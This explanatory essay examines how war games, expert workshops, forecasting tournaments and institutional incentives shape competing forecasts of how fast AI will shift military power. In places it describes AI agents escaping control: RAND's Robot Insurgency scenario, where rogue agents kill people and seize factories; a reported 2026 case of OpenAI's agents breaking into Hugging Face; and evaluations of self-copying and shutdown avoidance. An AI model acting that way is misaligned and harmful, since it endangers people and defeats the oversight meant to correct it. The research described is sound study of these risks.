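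People who agree on what each comparison implies can still reach very different forecasts if they disagree about which one fits AI. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two people think an abrupt shift is 5 percent likely if AI resembles electricity and 60 percent likely if it resembles the bomb. The first gives electricity an 80 percent chance of being the right comparison and the bomb 20 percent, so her overall estimate is 16 percent (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 60). The second reverses those weights and arrives at 49 percent.

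More research on the 1940s or the 1520s could change the 5 and the 60, but it would not help much in choosing the weights. Horowitz told ChinaTalk that nobody yet knows how closely the military benefits of AI will track its technical progress. Evidence on that has to come from AI itself, such as how much of the work of adoption it can do and whether the leading laboratory's advantage grows or shrinks.

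## What war games and workshops have found

Researchers have also studied the disagreement by putting people in an imagined AI crisis and recording what they do. In a tabletop exercise, a simple kind of war game, participants play ministers, generals or company heads and respond to events the organizers describe. Other researchers have interviewed officials or collected essays from experts in several fields.

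The games are fairly good evidence that beliefs about how fast AI will improve affect decisions. Players who think the first country to reach AGI gains a lasting advantage recommend riskier actions than players who doubt it. But the games provide almost no evidence about who is right, because the organizers decide beforehand how fast AI improves.

### RAND's "Day After" exercises

RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports that RAND has run hundreds of simulations. Rich Girven, one of the researchers in charge, describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness." He says the team had run 52 sessions across nine scenarios when the first report on the games appeared.

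*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes games in which 10 to 16 players meet for two hours, usually playing the senior officials who advise the president on national security. An expert briefs them on a crisis 12 to 18 months in the future, and they discuss what to recommend. A second briefing then advances the scenario, and the crisis usually gets worse. Notetakers record what the players argued about and what they wished they had prepared.

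The Two Moonshots scenario is the most relevant to the dispute about military power. Players first learn from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party plans to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has reached what it considers AGI and asks the government for help.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of the scenario. Players who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. They also gave more thought to options that would help American AI but could make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players who worried most about AI's threat to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing.

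The players could not determine whether China's schedule was realistic or whether the company had built AGI. They also debated how a Chinese AGI would endanger the United States. They had to guess whether being first brings a lasting advantage, which is the main question on which gradualists and abrupt-shift theorists disagree, and they wanted the government to be able to judge this quickly.

Their guesses may not have caused their recommendations, since someone who already favors confronting China may find it easier to believe in a first-mover advantage. Still, the pattern fits Mueller's argument that stability depends on what leaders believe AGI can do.

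RAND ran another scenario, Cyber Surprise, six times. In it, China suddenly takes the lead in AI for cyber operations. The sudden lead is part of the briefing, so the players' responses can help Washington plan for such a surprise but cannot show how likely one is.

### An attack by an unknown enemy

In the Robot Insurgency scenario, the attacker turns out not to be a state. Four groups totaling 50 participants played it in 2025. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the others were analysts at RAND and elsewhere.

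In one game, a cyber attack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried it out. The agents have spread around the world and begun taking over factories.

The players' initial plans depended on whom they blamed. If China had done it, they considered it an act of war and wanted to act quickly to stop any move against Taiwan. If a rogue AI had done it, they needed China's help to lock down networks. They thought doing both would be very hard. All four groups wanted a private channel to Beijing for discussing rogue AI, set up before any crisis.

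This matters for the military balance because a government could blame its rival for an act that no government ordered. The designers chose the week of uncertainty, but it has since proved realistic. In July 2026, OpenAI took about a week to learn that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face.

Players in all four groups also doubted that the United States could shut down vulnerable systems selectively or on a large scale. RAND's games on economic disruption produced similar doubts. Drawing on 26 of those games, Shenk, Girven and colleagues (2026) warn in *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* that the disruption could outpace every tool the government has. IST's survey respondents also worried about how slowly their institutions adapt. People who choose to spend two hours on a simulated AGI crisis may be more worried than their colleagues,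 but many know from experience how government works.

The method has spread to other risks and other countries. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants about a pandemic caused by an AI-generated virus. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in the same format with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Neither set of exercises was about the balance of military power.

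### Games from the AI-risk side

AI-risk researchers have their own games, which follow the whole AI race instead of a single crisis. In Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and AI companies. Over several turns, they choose what to develop and whether to compete or cooperate, and their choices affect later turns. In RAND's format, by contrast, the organizers write the second turn before the players discuss the first.

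In 2024, Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues published a report on the game Intelligence Rising, based on what facilitators had seen in 43 games over four years. Races between teams tended to be destabilizing. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last. Cybersecurity was very important because a team that could not protect its technology could lose its lead through theft. The facilitators' impressions are useful, but they also helped design the game. Most of the games were also played before AI agents could work for hours on their own.

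The AI Futures Project ran about 25 tabletop exercises while writing *AI 2027*. Players take roles such as the American president, the Chinese leadership, the head of an AI company and the AI systems. These exercises are a good way to notice moves that a single author would miss, such as a president refusing to believe the company's warnings. But if a game starts from the scenario's assumptions about how quickly AI speeds up research, a similar ending is not independent evidence for the scenario.

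In both kinds of game, players found that they needed to know what rival laboratories could do, and cyber attacks and dealings with China played a large role. People who expect gradual change and people who expect an abrupt shift could both accept these findings and still disagree about whether a crisis would develop over a week or a decade.

### Why a game cannot measure pace

A tabletop exercise cannot measure how fast AI will change military power because its designers choose the speed. In Robot Insurgency, the agents spread around the world in a week because the designers wrote that into the second briefing. If they had allowed a year, the players could have spent much of it isolating power stations and building backups. The crisis would have been very different, but the exercise still wouldn't have shown how fast real agents spread.

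RAND's designers also tell players to assume that technology and world politics have hardly changed from the present, except for changes written into the scenario. This keeps the game simple enough to play in two hours, but it leaves out most of the adoption and counter-adaptation that gradualists care about.

Organizers have the same power in conventional war games. In Millennium Challenge 2002, an American exercise involving thousands of troops, the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper commanded the enemy force and sank 16 American ships in a surprise attack. The organizers returned the ships to the game and restricted what he could do next. They had other things to test with the troops, but the American victory that followed was poor evidence of how a real war would go.

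Games can still prepare people well for weapons they already understand. Admiral Chester Nimitz said after the Second World War that games at the Naval War College had anticipated everything in the war with Japan except the kamikaze attacks. The players knew roughly what ships and aircraft could do. A superintelligence might produce many surprises like the kamikaze, which designers could not include in a game because nobody would have thought of them.

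Using AI as the opponent does not remove this problem. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes an exercise on July 21, 2026, in which members of two House committees played Washington and an AI agent played Beijing in a crisis set in the summer of 2027. The designers had trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. Such an agent may imitate Beijing more consistently than an American analyst would, and researchers can run it many times. However, the documented operations include only those that were discovered, and they show how China behaved with the tools it had then. The agent is therefore a better guide to how China behaves now than to what it would do with a large lead in AI.

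Games are more useful for studying choices. Booth and Reddie (2026) point out in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* that a successful threat leaves no evidence, because no attack happens. Researchers cannot easily count the attacks that deterrence prevented, but in a game they can watch players decide whether to attack.

Researchers could use games in the same way to study how people respond to different speeds. Suppose 20 groups play the same crisis. An adviser tells ten of them that the rival's lead will last three months and the other ten that it will last three years. If far more groups in one set recommend attacking the rival's data centers, the difference probably comes from the expected length of the lead. Smith and colleagues have suggested a similar test for future runs of Robot Insurgency, in which they may let players trace the attack quickly to see whether that helps.

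Games can also persuade people without giving them evidence. In October 2026, Curi reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that AI companies were rehearsing for the aftermath of a catastrophe, most likely a cyber attack. Lawson (2026) objects in *The Day After 2* that Americans have heard such warnings about cyber attacks for thirty years, and that journalists treat the scenario itself as evidence of the threat.

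Lawson is right that rehearsing for a disaster doesn't make it more likely. But thirty years of premature warnings are also weak evidence about AI agents that did not exist until recently. The break-in at Hugging Face is much better evidence than the rehearsals or the warnings because it was a real event.

### What interviews and essays have added

For their February 2026 paper, Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior national security leaders and some experts on the economics of AI. Many of the leaders stressed adoption, as Danzig did. They also worried that AI would leave less time for decisions and make war politically easier. None of them was confident that they could predict the future. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, called the problem "massive uncertainty." Some people tell decision makers that AI will end the human race, while others tell them that it cannot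 add four-digit numbers.

Another expert said that officials lack "visceral belief" rather than information. A tabletop exercise may be the quickest way to create that belief, which makes Lawson's objection more serious. A player who spends two hours fighting rogue AI agents may come away convinced that such agents are coming soon, without learning anything new about how likely they are.

Pruet and colleagues use submarines to illustrate what is at stake. They imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. By 2040, navies would have a century's worth of progress at the old rate. The last of the 12 Columbia-class missile submarines the United States plans to build would not yet have gone on its first patrol, but sensors would already be 50 years beyond the level planners expected for the end of its service life.

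The tenfold speed-up is an assumption, as it would be in a game, and the outcome depends heavily on it. If AI only doubled the rate of progress, those ten years would bring 20 years of advances, and the navy would have much more time to respond.

They also explain how steady progress in AI could have sudden military effects. Suppose a retreat looks safe for five moves but cuts off the army's fuel on the sixth. An AI that plans five moves ahead recommends the retreat, and one that plans six moves ahead rejects it. Improving the AI from four moves to five does not help it avoid this trap, but improving it from five to six does. A country whose AI plans further ahead could set traps that its opponent cannot see.

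This is a good reason not to assume that gradual technical progress means gradual military change. It is less clear how often real wars contain such traps. Chance and missing information limit how far ahead anyone can plan reliably, so a planner that looks further ahead may gain less in a war than in chess.

Pruet and colleagues want AI laboratories to provide much more information, especially about how much AI speeds up militarily important science. OpenAI, which published the paper, has an interest in presenting AI companies as indispensable to national security. But the laboratories have evidence that defense analysts need and can't get elsewhere.

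RAND and Perry World House commissioned essays from people who seldom write for the same readers. The volume contains both Fearon's doubts about a disarming strike and Brundage's forecast that AI will soon do most computer-based work. The discussion that the Federation of American Scientists summarized in January 2026 also helped describe the risks but did not estimate how fast the military balance would shift. Collections like these show the range of opinion well, but an author can make a strong case without saying what evidence would change his mind.

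### An adversarial collaboration on AI risk

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why and to agree on evidence that would test their views. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, organized one about AI in 2023. Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

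Twenty-two people took part. The "concerned" participants, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent. The "skeptical" participants, most of them superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments), put it at 0.12 percent. Over several weeks, the two groups read and discussed each other's arguments and looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates of the risk.

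Neither group moved much toward the other. One promising question for narrowing the disagreement was whether evaluators would find before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But even one of the best questions was expected to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

Rosenberg and colleagues did not think misunderstanding was the main cause of the disagreement, since the participants had spent so long on each other's arguments. The two groups disagreed less about the next few years than about later decades. The skeptics tended to expect slower change and to distrust long chains of theoretical reasoning.

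The groups' forecasts were much closer over a thousand-year period. The skeptics saw a 30 percent chance, and the concerned participants a 40 percent chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being in that time. The forecasts were closer partly because this question included outcomes milder than extinction. But the result also suggests that much of the original disagreement was about how soon AI would do great harm, which resembles the disagreement between gradualists and abrupt-shift theorists.

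No published study appears to have used this method with defense analysts and AI-risk researchers to examine how fast military power could shift. The joint article in Asterisk by the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams comes closest, but both teams write mainly about AI rather than defense.

In a hypothetical study of this kind, two people first estimate the chance of an abrupt shift if AGI arrives. They then estimate how likely AI is, by the end of 2028, to succeed in an exercise where it must keep well-defended, isolated military networks down for a week. Each person also says what their first estimate would be if AI succeeded and if it failed.

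| | Chance that AI succeeds | Chance of an abrupt shift now | If AI succeeds | If AI fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradualist | 20% | 10% | 26% | 6% |
| Abrupt-shift theorist | 60% | 60% | 70% | 45% |
| Difference | | 50 points | 44 points | 39 points |

The test narrows the gap whatever the result, because the person it surprises more also changes his estimate more. Both would expect the gap to shrink by eight to ten points, nearly a fifth of their disagreement. Real participants might move much less, as they did in the 2023 study. Researchers would then at least learn that cyber attack was not the main crux and could try another question, such as how long each new drone in Ukraine keeps its advantage.

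Analysts can measure some parts of the pace without agreeing about superintelligence. Pruet and colleagues propose tracking how long a country would take to get its computing power running for a national purpose once it decided to do so. A government could find out by holding a drill with the companies that own the data centers. If the switch took two days, a country with a short lead in AI could start using that lead almost at once. If it took six months, a rival three months behind would catch up before the leader had started.

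## How the two communities form estimates, and what they are rewarded for

Most defense analysts reason from what armed forces have done before, while most AI-risk researchers reason from how fast AI is improving. A similar difference arose in 2023, when experts worried about AI and skeptics spent weeks on each other's arguments and still disagreed, partly because they trusted different kinds of reasoning.

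Neither group has a forecasting record good enough to settle how fast AI will change military power. Members of both groups also stand to gain from particular answers, but these incentives are a poor guide to who is wrong because they conflict within each group.

### Past wars and trend lines

Defense analysts usually begin with precedents, as Biddle did with tank losses and Ding and Dafoe did with naval radio. They then look at budgets and programs. If a navy has not ordered a new submarine, it will not have a fleet of them in five years, however good the design is. Analysts also study particular opponents, for example by reading what Chinese officers write. All this evidence is about real militaries, but none of it concerns a technology that improved itself, so it would give little warning of one.

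AI-risk researchers more often start from a growth curve. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) centers on how much "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) it would take to build an AI that can do all the coding in AI research. The forecasters estimate this amount partly from how much AI already speeds up research and how much money it earns. Their full model also represents recursive self-improvement by letting AI's contribution to research change how fast effective compute grows.

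Anyone who doubts an assumption in such a model can change it and see how the forecast date changes. But the model covers only AI research, so researchers write scenarios such as *AI 2027* to describe how automated programming could lead to one country disarming a rival. A detailed scenario can be persuasive without being likely. If it has ten steps, each 90 percent likely given that the earlier ones happen, the whole sequence has only about a 35 percent chance of happening as described.

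AI-risk researchers also give a lot of attention to outcomes they may consider unlikely. If a disaster has a 5 percent chance of happening and would do 100 times as much harm as an ordinary setback, its expected harm is five times that of a setback that is certain. Defense planners reason this way about nuclear war. A researcher who writes only about decisive advantage may therefore not expect it to happen, and part of the dispute is over what to prepare for.

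### How well security officials judge uncertainty

The best evidence on the judgment of national security officials comes from political scientist Jeffrey Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), which analyzed 63,130 judgments by 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. The participants were attending advanced courses in Canada, Norway and the United States and at the NATO Defense College. In most classes, more than 90 percent of students took part, so the sample is much less self-selected than IST's.

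Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined. Statements that officials rated 90 percent likely were true 57 percent of the time, and statements they rated 10 percent likely were true 32 percent of the time. When officials were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

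Friedman scored each answer by squaring the difference between the stated probability and 1 if the statement was true, or 0 if it was false. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers "50 percent" every time scores 0.25. The average official scored 0.28, and 68 percent of officials would have done better by answering "50 percent" to every question.

The officials could tell more likely statements from less likely ones, but they lost the benefit by being overconfident. Saying "90 percent" about statements that are true 57 percent of the time gives an average score of 0.354, which is worse than the 0.245 from saying "57 percent" about the same statements.

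The officials also tended to overestimate the chance of whatever the question proposed. Friedman asked some officials for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others for the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two groups' average answers should add up to 100 percent. Across 280 such pairs, the total averaged 110 percent.

This bias could distort answers about AI in either direction. Officials may give too high a number when asked how likely it is that a lead in AI would be decisive, and also when asked how likely it is that rivals would keep up. Friedman suggests that the bias contributes to threat inflation, the habit of treating a danger as nearly certain when the evidence is ambiguous. In 2002, American analysts concluded that Iraq was importing aluminum tubes to enrich uranium, but Iraq was using them to build conventional rockets.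 The analysts might have been less sure if they had compared the two explanations.

The officials were answering quickly, from intuition. Careful analysis can instead produce underconfidence, which an earlier study cited by Friedman found across 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian intelligence unit. Overconfidence is also not unique to defense, since members of the public who took one of the surveys online did about as badly.

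The study is therefore a good reason to distrust near-certainty about AI from anyone in national security, but it does not favor either view of how fast AI will transform military power. It also suggests that a brief warning can improve forecasts. Officials who first spent two minutes reading about their predecessors' overconfidence scored 0.274 on average, compared with 0.291 for those who did not (lower is better).

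### How forecasts about AI have turned out

Experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) expected much slower AI progress than occurred on some questions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 of them, and its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions whose answers were known by 2025. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given that outcome an 8.6 percent chance and the superforecasters 2.3 percent. Across four measures of AI progress, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average chance of 24.6 percent, and the superforecasters 9.7 percent.

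Superforecasters have also overestimated technological progress. They expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines actually did. Like gradualist defense analysts, superforecasters often base their estimates on how rarely similar things have happened before. That habit may have made their AI forecasts worse, but the same caution would have improved their carbon capture forecasts.

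People who expect rapid progress have a better record on AI capabilities. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores forecasts by 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. The table compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results.

| Question | Forecast | Result | The forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
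| AI research tasks (human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| Very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| Repairing real software | 88% | 80.9% | Too fast |
| Ordinary computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% | Too slow |
| Hacking competition tasks | 62% | 82% | Too slow |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
| Americans calling technology the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% | Too fast |

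They did best on tests of AI research and mathematics and worst on money and public opinion, where their errors went in opposite directions. Military power is more like money and public opinion, because it depends on how people and institutions respond to AI.

Epoch AI estimates that the three companies' revenue grew nearly fivefold in a year, so customers took up AI faster than even these enthusiasts expected. This counts against the gradualists' view, but it is weak evidence of fast military change, because a business can buy a subscription without reorganizing, just as an officer can use a chatbot without changing how a brigade fights.

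Aschenbrenner erred the other way. *Situational Awareness a Two-Year Scorecard* puts AI revenue well behind the roughly $100 billion a year he had sketched, with the most generous estimate from March 2026 at about $60 billion. The scorecard leaves Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI by 2027 open and marks his forecasts of superintelligence and decisive advantage as pending. These forecasts, which can't be scored yet, are the ones that matter most to the military question.

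Progress has also been slower than *AI 2027* predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's own forecasters judged that measurable progress had gone at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, a rate at which a year in the scenario would take about 18 months. *AI 2027 Tracker*, an outside count, rated 27 of the scenario's 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, and four as behind. Most of the rest were just emerging or could not yet be tested.

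After grading the scenario, Kokotajlo moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, citing faster growth in the length of tasks AI can complete. A good forecaster should respond to new evidence, but a navy can hardly plan its fleet around a date that moves by more than a year within a few months.

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no link between forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions and their views of long-term risks. A good record over two years is therefore little reason to trust someone's forecasts about the next twenty. The people whose forecasts about the mathematics olympiad were closest have earned some trust about next year's models, but much less about whether those models could disarm China.

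Defense analysts have no comparable record on AI, largely because they seldom put numbers in their forecasts. When a gradualist writes that change will take "years or decades," almost any outcome except a sudden collapse would fit that forecast. Military organizations do make dated forecasts about their own programs, and these are not always cautious. The US Army, for example, missed its target for artillery shells.

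### AI safety as a culture

Some critics attribute AI-risk researchers' forecasts to the community they belong to. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes that community as an "epistemic community," a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. The paper examines the community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

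In their account, recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. They imagine a computer science student who joins a reading group, follows online debates about humanity's future, chooses a career based on those debates and builds language models at a technology company. Former members of the reading group go on to work at companies, universities and policy organizations, and bring the same ideas into public debate. Funding also helped, including grants from a fund that the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried backed until his exchange went bankrupt in 2022.

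Agreement among forecasters is weaker evidence if many of them learned from the same few essays than if they formed their views independently. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* makes the related point that researchers who built their own institutions outside universities escaped some of academia's drawbacks but may also have lost some of its strengths.

Ahmed has gone further in public. The summary of a podcast interview, *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, describes a community that keeps renewing its own sense of urgency, much of it rooted in fear that China will build AGI first. If this is accurate, it would help explain why abrupt-shift scenarios so often involve a race between two countries, though the race could still be real.

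AI-risk researchers disagree among themselves. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts and found more opposition than expected to the field's standard views, including the view that AI seizing power is the main threat.

A sociologist could describe defense analysis in similar terms. Officers attend the same war colleges, read the same theorists and depend on the same institutions for promotion. Knowing how a belief spreads helps in judging how many people reached it independently, but not whether it is true.

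Zweibelson divides the debate into three "tribes." "Boomers" think AI will hit a limit and remain a tool, "doomers" expect catastrophe, and "groomers" think AGI is unstoppable but could bring abundance if people prepare for it carefully. Zweibelson describes the boomers as being in denial, so the labels reflect a participant's view of the debate.

Zweibelson's tribes also fit the military dispute badly. Doomers and groomers disagree about whether AGI will be good for humanity, but both expect it to transform the world quickly. No tribe covers people who expect AGI by 2032 but think armies will need many more years to use it, though IST's survey suggests that such people are common. Classing them as "boomers" would attribute to them an argument about the limits of AI that they never made.

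### Who gains from which forecast

Zweibelson adapts an old Washington saying that people's views depend on the jobs they hold. The armed forces and their backers have reasons to favor gradual change. Officers have built careers on crewed aircraft and large ships, contractors earn money building them, and legislators want to keep the jobs, so all three groups would lose if AI were about to make these weapons obsolete.

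But defense institutions can also gain from alarm. Lindsay argues that the contractors and procurement offices now building AI weapons benefit from talk of a Chinese or Russian victory in the race for superintelligence. He calls this *securitization*, and gives the example of people exaggerating the threat of catastrophic cyber war relative to more common but mundane threats such as espionage. Officials in the same institution may have opposite interests in the forecast, depending on whether they run an AI program or a fighter program.

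Technology companies have mixed interests too. Investors pay more for a product that might decide which nations prevail, and a defense ministry might as well. Lindsay adds that AI companies call for safety rules that would also benefit them by hindering new competitors. But a company that convinces the government it is building a decisive weapon risks a government takeover.

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, Leicht extends the argument to safety advocates. A Republican administration that dislikes regulating commercial products might still agree to make a strategic military technology safer, so advocates have a reason to describe AI as one. Leicht's example of mixed interests is *Superintelligence Strategy*, co-written by a leading safety advocate, a former head of Google and Alexandr Wang. Wang ran Scale AI, which had recently won a major defense contract.

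However, this framing does not benefit safety advocates who fear a race, because they have a reason to play down what the winner would gain. Katzke and Futerman, for example, argue that racing to superintelligence is self-defeating, and a government that expected to dominate the world by winning would be harder to persuade.

Leicht worries that confident predictions of military control could help cause that control, because companies and policy groups adjust to what they think is coming. Since Leicht's essay, the Pentagon has put commercial models on its networks, and the president has ordered agencies to get new models faster. This fits Leicht's worry, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the predictions were right about AI's military value.

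Lindsay also objects to the logic of AGI forecasts. He quotes a book by Henry Kissinger and three coauthors that expects AI to bring both order and chaos, and points out that anything follows from a contradiction. This is fair criticism of a writer who asserts both outcomes at once, but it doesn't apply to a forecaster who gives one outcome a 30 percent chance and the other 20 percent.

Lindsay estimates that the chance of AGI by 2041 is approximately zero, which is as confident as anything he criticizes. His estimate is for a single system that exceeds people in all cognitive areas, which is closer to what others call superintelligence. Even so, Friedman's officials were often wrong when they felt certain, so a forecast of almost zero needs very strong support.

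### What a motive can and cannot show

When people benefit from a conclusion, that is a reason to check it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a company's new model would give an army a decisive advantage, and then the company announces that it would. The company would say so 90 percent of the time if it were true and, because it wants the contract, 60 percent of the time if it were false. The announcement should therefore raise the estimate to 27 percent. If the claim came instead from an independent tester, who would make it 90 percent of the time if it were true but only 10 percent of the time if it were false, it should raise the estimate from 20 to 69 percent.

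The company's motive makes its claim weak evidence, but the claim still raises the estimate slightly. It would lower the estimate only if the company were more likely to make the claim if it were false than if it were true.

The 421 forecasters' predictions show how reasoning from motives can fail. Among the tests of AI capability, they were furthest off on hacking, which bears directly on the military question. According to Epoch AI, many of them expected companies to be reluctant to report high hacking scores, because these would attract scrutiny. They appear to have lowered their forecasts partly for this reason. The companies reported the scores anyway, and the result was 20 points above the median forecast.

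A company's motive can be hard to identify. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress. This seemed to go against the company's interest in looking advanced, but it might also have wanted to reassure regulators. The report's figures are more useful than any guess about why the company published it.

### People and money on both sides

Philanthropists who worry about AI now pay for some of the work that defense analysts do on it. Kreps and colleagues' volume came partly from RAND's Geopolitics of AGI Initiative, which RAND funds from its own income and from gifts. The initiative's named donors and advisers include Good Ventures, Longview, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving, which employs Binder), and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype who has long supported research on the dangers of AI. RAND states that donors have no influence over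 its findings.

The volume supports that statement, since it published both Fearon and Brundage, and Horowitz was one of its editors. But donors can influence which questions researchers ask without influencing their answers. With different funding, some of the same people might have spent those months studying shipyards. The Future of Life Institute's support for IST's survey raises the same issue.

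People also move between the two communities. Beall went from the Pentagon to warning about AGI, and Collins went from DeepMind to the White House. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting program, according to the biographies he and Kokotajlo published with the scenario. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, an essay on recruiting for the field, lists RAND alongside METR and Anthropic's safety teams as organizations that do AI safety work.

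This makes agreement between the two communities harder to interpret. If a RAND analyst and an AI-risk researcher both expect AGI by 2030, they may have reached that estimate independently, one may have learned it from the other, or they may have been colleagues two years earlier.
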